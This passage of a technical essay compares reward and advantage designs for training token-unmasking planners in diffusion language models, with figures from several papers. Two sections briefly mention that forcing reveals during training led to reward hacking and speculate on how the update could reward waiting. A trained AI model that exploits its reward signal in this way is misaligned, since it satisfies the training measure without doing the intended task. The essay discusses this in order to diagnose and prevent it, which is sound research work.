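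With the additive reward at α = 1, the planner learned to reveal everything at once, using the minimum number of passes for every question. Jazbec and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every answer is wrong, which are common early in training. Every answer in such a group gets the same correctness reward, so the fastest wrong answer gets the highest advantage. The planner then learns to reveal more at once, which makes right answers even rarer.

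The collapsed planner received much less additive reward than it could have. With blocks of 32 tokens, revealing all the tokens in a block at once takes eight passes and gets 20.6% of GSM8K questions right, for an average reward of about 0.17. The planner trained with the multiplicative reward at α = 1 got 76.6% right in 50.7 passes, which would have earned about 0.57 under the additive reward. Revealing everything at once was therefore a local optimum, as standing still can be for a robot that has not yet learned to walk.

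The multiplicative reward prevented this collapse because a wrong answer gets zero reward, however fast it is. But if every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from that group. This assumes that r is strictly 1 or 0. Jazbec and colleagues took their scoring from d1, an earlier method for training diffusion models, and any partial credit in it would leave some signal. Losing these groups is tolerable on GSM8K, because even the crudest decoding gets one answer in five right. On MATH it gets only 7.6% right, so a new planner would learn nothing from many more groups.

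dUltra also adds its reward terms together, but its pre-trained planner could already produce right answers. That may be why it did not collapse towards haste.

### When speed is worth too much

At α = 3, a right answer that takes 32 passes receives 1.6 times the reward of one that takes 64. At α = 10, it receives 4.7 times the reward, so a planner could cut its passes from 64 to 32, lose three quarters of its right answers and still receive more total reward.

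Training at α = 10 was less stable, which Jazbec and colleagues attribute to the steep slope of the reward. When training succeeded, the planner solved 35.2% of GSM8K problems in 10.3 passes, twice the accuracy of Fast-dLLM at a similar speed (17.5% in 10.6 passes). It often revealed a whole block at once but slowed in the last block, where it had to write the numerical answer.

An accuracy of 35.2% is still poor, but the reward favors the behavior that produces it. The next table estimates the reward that two of the trained planners would receive on GSM8K under each value of α, based on their average number of passes.

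| Planner | Accuracy | Passes | Reward at α = 3 | Reward at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at α = 3 | 75.5% | 46.2 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Trained at α = 10 | 35.2% | 10.3 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

Jazbec and colleagues tried to get planners between these two by training with α set to each whole number from 1 to 10. For α of 4 and above, each run ended close to one of the two planners in the table, and a higher α did not always give the faster one. This may be partly because, by the same estimate, the two planners would earn equal rewards at α = 4.8 on GSM8K and at α = 3.3 on MATH, so near these values chance could decide which one a run produces. Jazbec and colleagues trained only one planner per value in this sweep.

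Intermediate planners do exist, however. Jazbec and colleagues took the planner they had trained at α = 1 and multiplied its probabilities of revealing a token by a constant at test time, a method borrowed from dUltra. This gave a smooth trade-off between speed and accuracy. At around 25 passes on MATH500, the adjusted planner got 20% of answers right, compared with 10% for Fast-dLLM. A designer could therefore penalize time only lightly during training and choose the speed afterwards.

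At α = 0, a finished answer earned the same reward however long it took. The planner trained with this reward used 135.8 passes on GSM8K and got 80.5% right. It kept revealing tokens even though it had an incentive to decode slowly and learned from negative advantages, so those two conditions are not enough to make a planner stop acting. Unlike in dUltra, the language model was frozen, the planner started from random weights and unfinished answers scored badly. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences kept the planner from stopping.

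### Letting unfinished answers fail

If every draw in a pass came up "no" at test time, Jazbec and colleagues revealed the token with the highest probability. They did not do this in training, where they let the planner fail and scored the unfinished answer with its gaps.

They had found that forcing a reveal during training led to reward hacking, but they don't describe the hack. One way this could happen is through the update. Suppose the planner's highest reveal probability for any token is 0.1, it draws "no" for every token, and the fallback rule reveals that most likely token anyway. The recorded decision is still "leave hidden", so if the answer is right, the update rewards the planner for waiting even though the fallback revealed the token. With an advantage A, the update lowers that token's score by 0.1 × A, whereas it would have raised the score by 0.9 × A if the planner had drawn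 the reveal itself.

Letting unfinished answers fail works only while some rollouts in a group finish. If none do, another technique from Jazbec and colleagues, which they call expert steering, could help. It adds one rollout by Fast-dLLM to each group of eight. If the planner's eight rollouts all earned 0 and the expert's earned 0.7, the expert's advantage would be +0.62 and each of the others would get −0.08. The planner would then have an active example to imitate, even if it had stopped acting itself.

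Expert steering was designed for a different problem, which was that a planner free to reveal tokens anywhere in a 256-token answer rarely came across the left-to-right order that works well. With the expert's help, the best accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% in 93.3 passes to 77.2% in 70.5 passes. But training became much less stable, and several values of α led to nearly identical planners. Expert steering was not tested on a planner that had already stopped acting.

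### Efficiency credit for right answers only

A correct answer can still get a negative advantage under either of Jazbec and colleagues' rewards if the other answers in its group were faster. Two methods for language models prevent this by treating correctness and efficiency separately.

*AdaTIR* trains models to solve maths problems with fewer calls to a Python interpreter. It computes one advantage from correctness, A_acc, and another from the number of tool calls, A_eff. A wrong answer gets A_acc alone. A right answer gets

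A_acc + β × clip(A_eff, −δ|A_acc| − η, δ|A_acc| + η),

with β = 0.9, δ = 0.99 and η = 0.0001. The clip keeps the efficiency part smaller than the correctness part. For example, if 12 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an A_acc of +0.58, and its final advantage must lie between +0.06 and +1.09. The penalty on tool calls applies only when more than 20% of the group is right, so the model can call tools freely on hard questions.

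A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way learned to skip tool calls mainly on questions it could answer without them. On GSM8K, it made 0.02 tool calls per question and reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 0.83 calls and 91.0% under ordinary GRPO. On the harder AIME 2024, it made 1.45 calls and reached 37.1%, compared with 2.02 calls and 33.8%.

The evidence for the clip itself is thinner. It comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could make at most one tool call per question.

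| Training | AIME 2024, accuracy | AIME 2024, calls | AIME 2025, accuracy | AIME 2025, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 26.7% | 0.90 | 26.7% | 0.97 |
| Tool penalty inside the reward | 30.0% | 0.33 | 20.0% | 0.27 |
| Separate, clipped advantages | 33.3% | 0.50 | 26.7% | 0.70 |

Each contest has 30 problems, so the three models solved 16, 15 and 18 out of 60 over both contests. Those differences could easily be luck. The training curves are stronger evidence. With the penalty inside the reward, the gradients exploded near step 1,100 and training collapsed, while the run with clipped advantages stayed stable.

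One weakness of the formula is that the model learns almost nothing about efficiency from the easiest questions, where saving tool calls does the least harm. When every answer in a group is right, A_acc is zero and the efficiency part is at most 0.00009.

The other weakness is that *AdaTIR* calculates A_eff by averaging the penalty over the whole group, including the wrong answers, which carry no penalty. Suppose the 12 right answers each make one tool call. Taken literally, the formula gives them all an A_eff of −0.58, although none is less efficient than another, and their final advantages shrink to +0.06. The 12 right answers then total about +0.8 and the four wrong ones −6.9, whereas ordinary GRPO keeps the two totals equal in size. A rule meant to protect right answers can therefore let the wrong ones dominate the update.

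Some underuse of tools also remained. *AdaTIR* classifies 26.5% of its model's failures on AIME as cases where the model should have used the tool but didn't, compared with 8.1% for the GRPO model. These figures exclude questions that both models got wrong.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* uses a simpler rule in its method, DEPO, which shortens the reasoning of language models. A right answer earns 1 point plus or minus a small amount for its length, a wrong one earns 0, and one that exceeds the length limit earns −1. After computing the advantages as usual, DEPO replaces them as follows:

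- right answer: max(A, the smallest positive advantage in the group)
- wrong answer: min(A, 0)

Suppose six of eight answers are wrong and two exceed the limit. The mean reward is −0.25, so ordinary GRPO would reinforce the six wrong answers, while DEPO sets their advantages to zero.

This protection can remove the incentive to be brief. If a group has only right answers and just one has a positive advantage, DEPO raises the other advantages to that value, so the long answers get as much credit as the short one. The same would happen with a planner. In the earlier example at p = 0.2, right answers at passes 3, 7 and 8 had advantages of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, and the full update pushed the planner towards speed by 0.28. Under DEPO's rule, all three would get +0.3, and the update would push the planner towards waiting by 0.18.

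DEPO cut the average response of a seven-billion-parameter model from 7,591 to 4,656 tokens and raised its average accuracy from 69.3% to 71.1%. Ordinary GRPO reached 71.3% with 7,263 tokens and was two to three points more accurate than DEPO on the two AIME contests. The clipping's contribution is uncertain. The paper compares training accuracy with and without clipping, but its ablation on test questions covers only the length penalty and a third component, which gives less credit to reasoning that comes after the model has found the answer.

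Both methods also depend on a reliable check of correctness. DEPO uses a second language model as the judge. If the judge marks a wrong answer as correct, the rule guarantees that answer a positive advantage, so training reinforces the error.

### Capping the cost

A penalty term can also be harmful because a few attempts incur enormous penalties. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (Zhang, Wang and Gao, 2026) studied this in simulated robots that had to reach a position and stay there. The reward gave credit for being near the target and subtracted β times the squared speed. One version capped the squared speed at 4.

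One of the robots was the Pendubot, a pendulum with two links that has to swing up and balance. Under the reward formula, hanging down scores −11 per time step and standing upright scores 1, so swinging up gains at most 12 points per step. At β = 1, if both links turn at 5 radians per second, the penalty is 50 points per step without the cap and 4 with it. With the cap, swinging up can therefore score higher than hanging still, even for a policy that is still clumsy early in training.

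The table shows the longest time each robot stayed at its target, from a single training run per setting. Franka is a robot arm with seven joints.

| Speed penalty | Pendubot | Franka |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.87 s | 14.58 s |
| β = 1, uncapped | 0.018 s | 0.008 s |
| β = 1, capped | 5.72 s | 9.46 s |

The cap gave the same large benefit in runs with five random seeds. But the robots did even better with no speed penalty. They could still learn to brake, because a robot that overshoots the target loses reward at later steps.

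A small penalty helped when the target did not fully specify the robot's pose. When Zhang and colleagues specified only where the Franka arm's hand should be, the arm held its hand in place but kept moving its joints, which were slow enough only 8.8% of the time. A penalty of β = 0.001 raised this to 77.5%.

They report that the robots failed without the cap, but not whether the robots stood still. Their explanation also involves the network that PPO trains to predict rewards. On the Pendubot, rare fast swings gave that network extreme targets, and its mean squared error was about 25,000 times larger without the cap. GRPO has no such network, so a cap could not help dUltra in this way.

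Inaction could get a positive advantage when a long failure lowers the group mean. In the earlier group of seven right answers, four wrong ones and a failure after 1,100 steps, the long failure gave each wrong answer an advantage of +0.63. If the step penalty were capped at 2 points, the group mean would be 0.63 and each wrong answer would have an advantage of −1.03.

For an unmasking planner, though, a cap on the penalty also removes the incentive to finish sooner once the cap is reached. At dUltra's rate for maths, a 2-point cap takes effect after 100 steps, so a rollout of 2,000 steps receives the same penalty as one of 100. With 32 candidates per pass, the average rollout reaches this cap once p falls to about 0.11. A cap makes sense when the penalty is for acting, because it limits how much a policy can lose by trying actions early in training. When the penalty is for waiting, its growth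 should push a slow planner to speed up, and a cap stops that growth.

### Action spaces without an idle option

A planner cannot stop acting if every pass must reveal at least one token. Jazbec and colleagues tested such a planner, called dynamic Plackett-Luce sampling. It draws the first token from all the hidden ones, with probabilities that depend on their scores. It then keeps drawing from the remaining tokens and a stop symbol, whose score is fixed at zero, until it draws the stop symbol. Lowering every token's score makes an early stop more likely, but the planner still reveals the first token it draws.

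This rule also applied in training, and the planner did about as well on GSM8K as the one with yes-or-no draws. Jazbec and colleagues report no reward hacking with this planner, though they saw it when they forced reveals on the other one. A likely reason is that the planner now chooses the compulsory token itself. The probability of that choice enters the update, so a right answer makes the choice more likely, rather than waiting.

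The laziest possible planner of this kind reveals one token per pass, which is slow but usable.

A stricter option is to reveal a fixed number of tokens per pass. The planner then chooses which tokens to reveal but has no control over speed, so the designer needs no efficiency reward. The drawback is that easy passages are revealed no faster than hard ones. On GSM8K with blocks of 32, a simple rule that always reveals the four most confident tokens takes 64 passes and gets 70.0% right. Fast-dLLM's threshold gets 79.2% right in about the same number of passes.

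*ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov et al., 2026) fixes the total number of model calls and the number of tokens that must be visible after each one. With a budget of eight calls for a 256-token answer, exactly 32 tokens must be visible after the first call, 64 after the second, and so on. The planner chooses which ones, and it may hide earlier tokens again so that the model can predict them anew with more context. The planner cannot fall behind this schedule, whatever it learns. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training skips groups whose answers all score the same.

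With LLaDA frozen, this planner solved 53.6% of GSM8K problems with 8 calls, 65.1% with 16, 72.8% with 32 and 79.7% with 64. Jazbec and colleagues' planner, when it could also reveal tokens anywhere in the answer, solved 54.8% in 27.1 passes without expert steering. Besides having a fixed budget, Shibaev and colleagues' planner differs in that it can hide tokens again. In a shorter training run with eight calls, removing this ability lowered its accuracy from 50.0% to 38.3%.

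The fixed budget may also make the planner's starting point less important. Shibaev and colleagues normally start from a rule that prefers confident tokens. When they removed that preference and started from random weights, the planner still reached 47.5%. By contrast, dUltra's planner, which controlled its own speed, needed pre-training to avoid revealing far too much at first.

The designer has to choose the budget before seeing the question, so a simple sum gets as many calls as a difficult proof. The planner trained for a given budget also generally does best at that budget, so a designer who wants several budgets may need several planners. Still, every planner Shibaev and colleagues tested became more accurate when they gave it more calls. Skipping uninformative groups takes extra computation, because the model has to generate the answers before anyone can know that they all scored the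 same.

### Which collapse each change prevents

These remedies differ from advantage clipping in two situations. The first is a group with only wrong answers, which made Jazbec and colleagues' additive planner rush. The second is a group in which one rollout fails quickly and the others are right, which pushes a planner towards waiting. The last column of the table applies each rule to the earlier group of four rollouts at p = 0.2, with a failure at pass 2 and right answers at passes 3, 7 and 8. The multiplicative reward uses α = 1 and a limit of 40 passes. Only the signs are comparable, because the rules put advantages on different scales.

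| Rule | What it relies on | Only wrong answers | Push after the fast failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive reward, nothing clipped | Right answers from the start | Fast ones gain | −0.68 |
| Advantage clipping at C = 0 | Good rollouts in most groups | Fast ones gain | +0.04 |
| Multiplicative reward | Some right answers, a limit on passes | No update | −0.44 |
| *AdaTIR*'s separate advantages | A reliable check of answers | No update | −0.67 at best |
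| DEPO's clipping by correctness | A reliable check of answers | No update | −0.68 |
| Additive reward, capped step penalty | A cap that rollouts rarely reach | Fast ones gain | −0.68 |
| At least one token per pass | A reward that favours speed | Depends on the reward | Can slow only to one token per pass |
| Fixed budget of calls | A suitable budget for every question | No update | Cannot change speed |

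All of the changes to the reward or to the credit for right answers still push the planner towards waiting, because they keep the penalty on the fast failure. Clipping negative advantages at zero removes that penalty, but it would not have stopped the additive planner from rushing.

The push towards waiting is useful when a planner makes mistakes by going too fast, but it becomes a problem when nothing makes the planner speed up again. Requiring at least one token per pass helps with this problem because every rollout then finishes. Correct answers therefore keep earning their reward, and at dUltra's rate for maths, an answer that takes 250 passes still scores 0.12 points more than one that takes 256. On code the difference is only 0.012 points, which the other terms could easily outweigh.

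Combining the multiplicative reward with advantage clipping would handle both situations. A group with only wrong answers would cause no update. In the group of four, the push would be −0.06 and would reach zero at p = 0.18, close to the planner's current value. None of these papers tests the combination, and it would still favor gambles, as clipping does.
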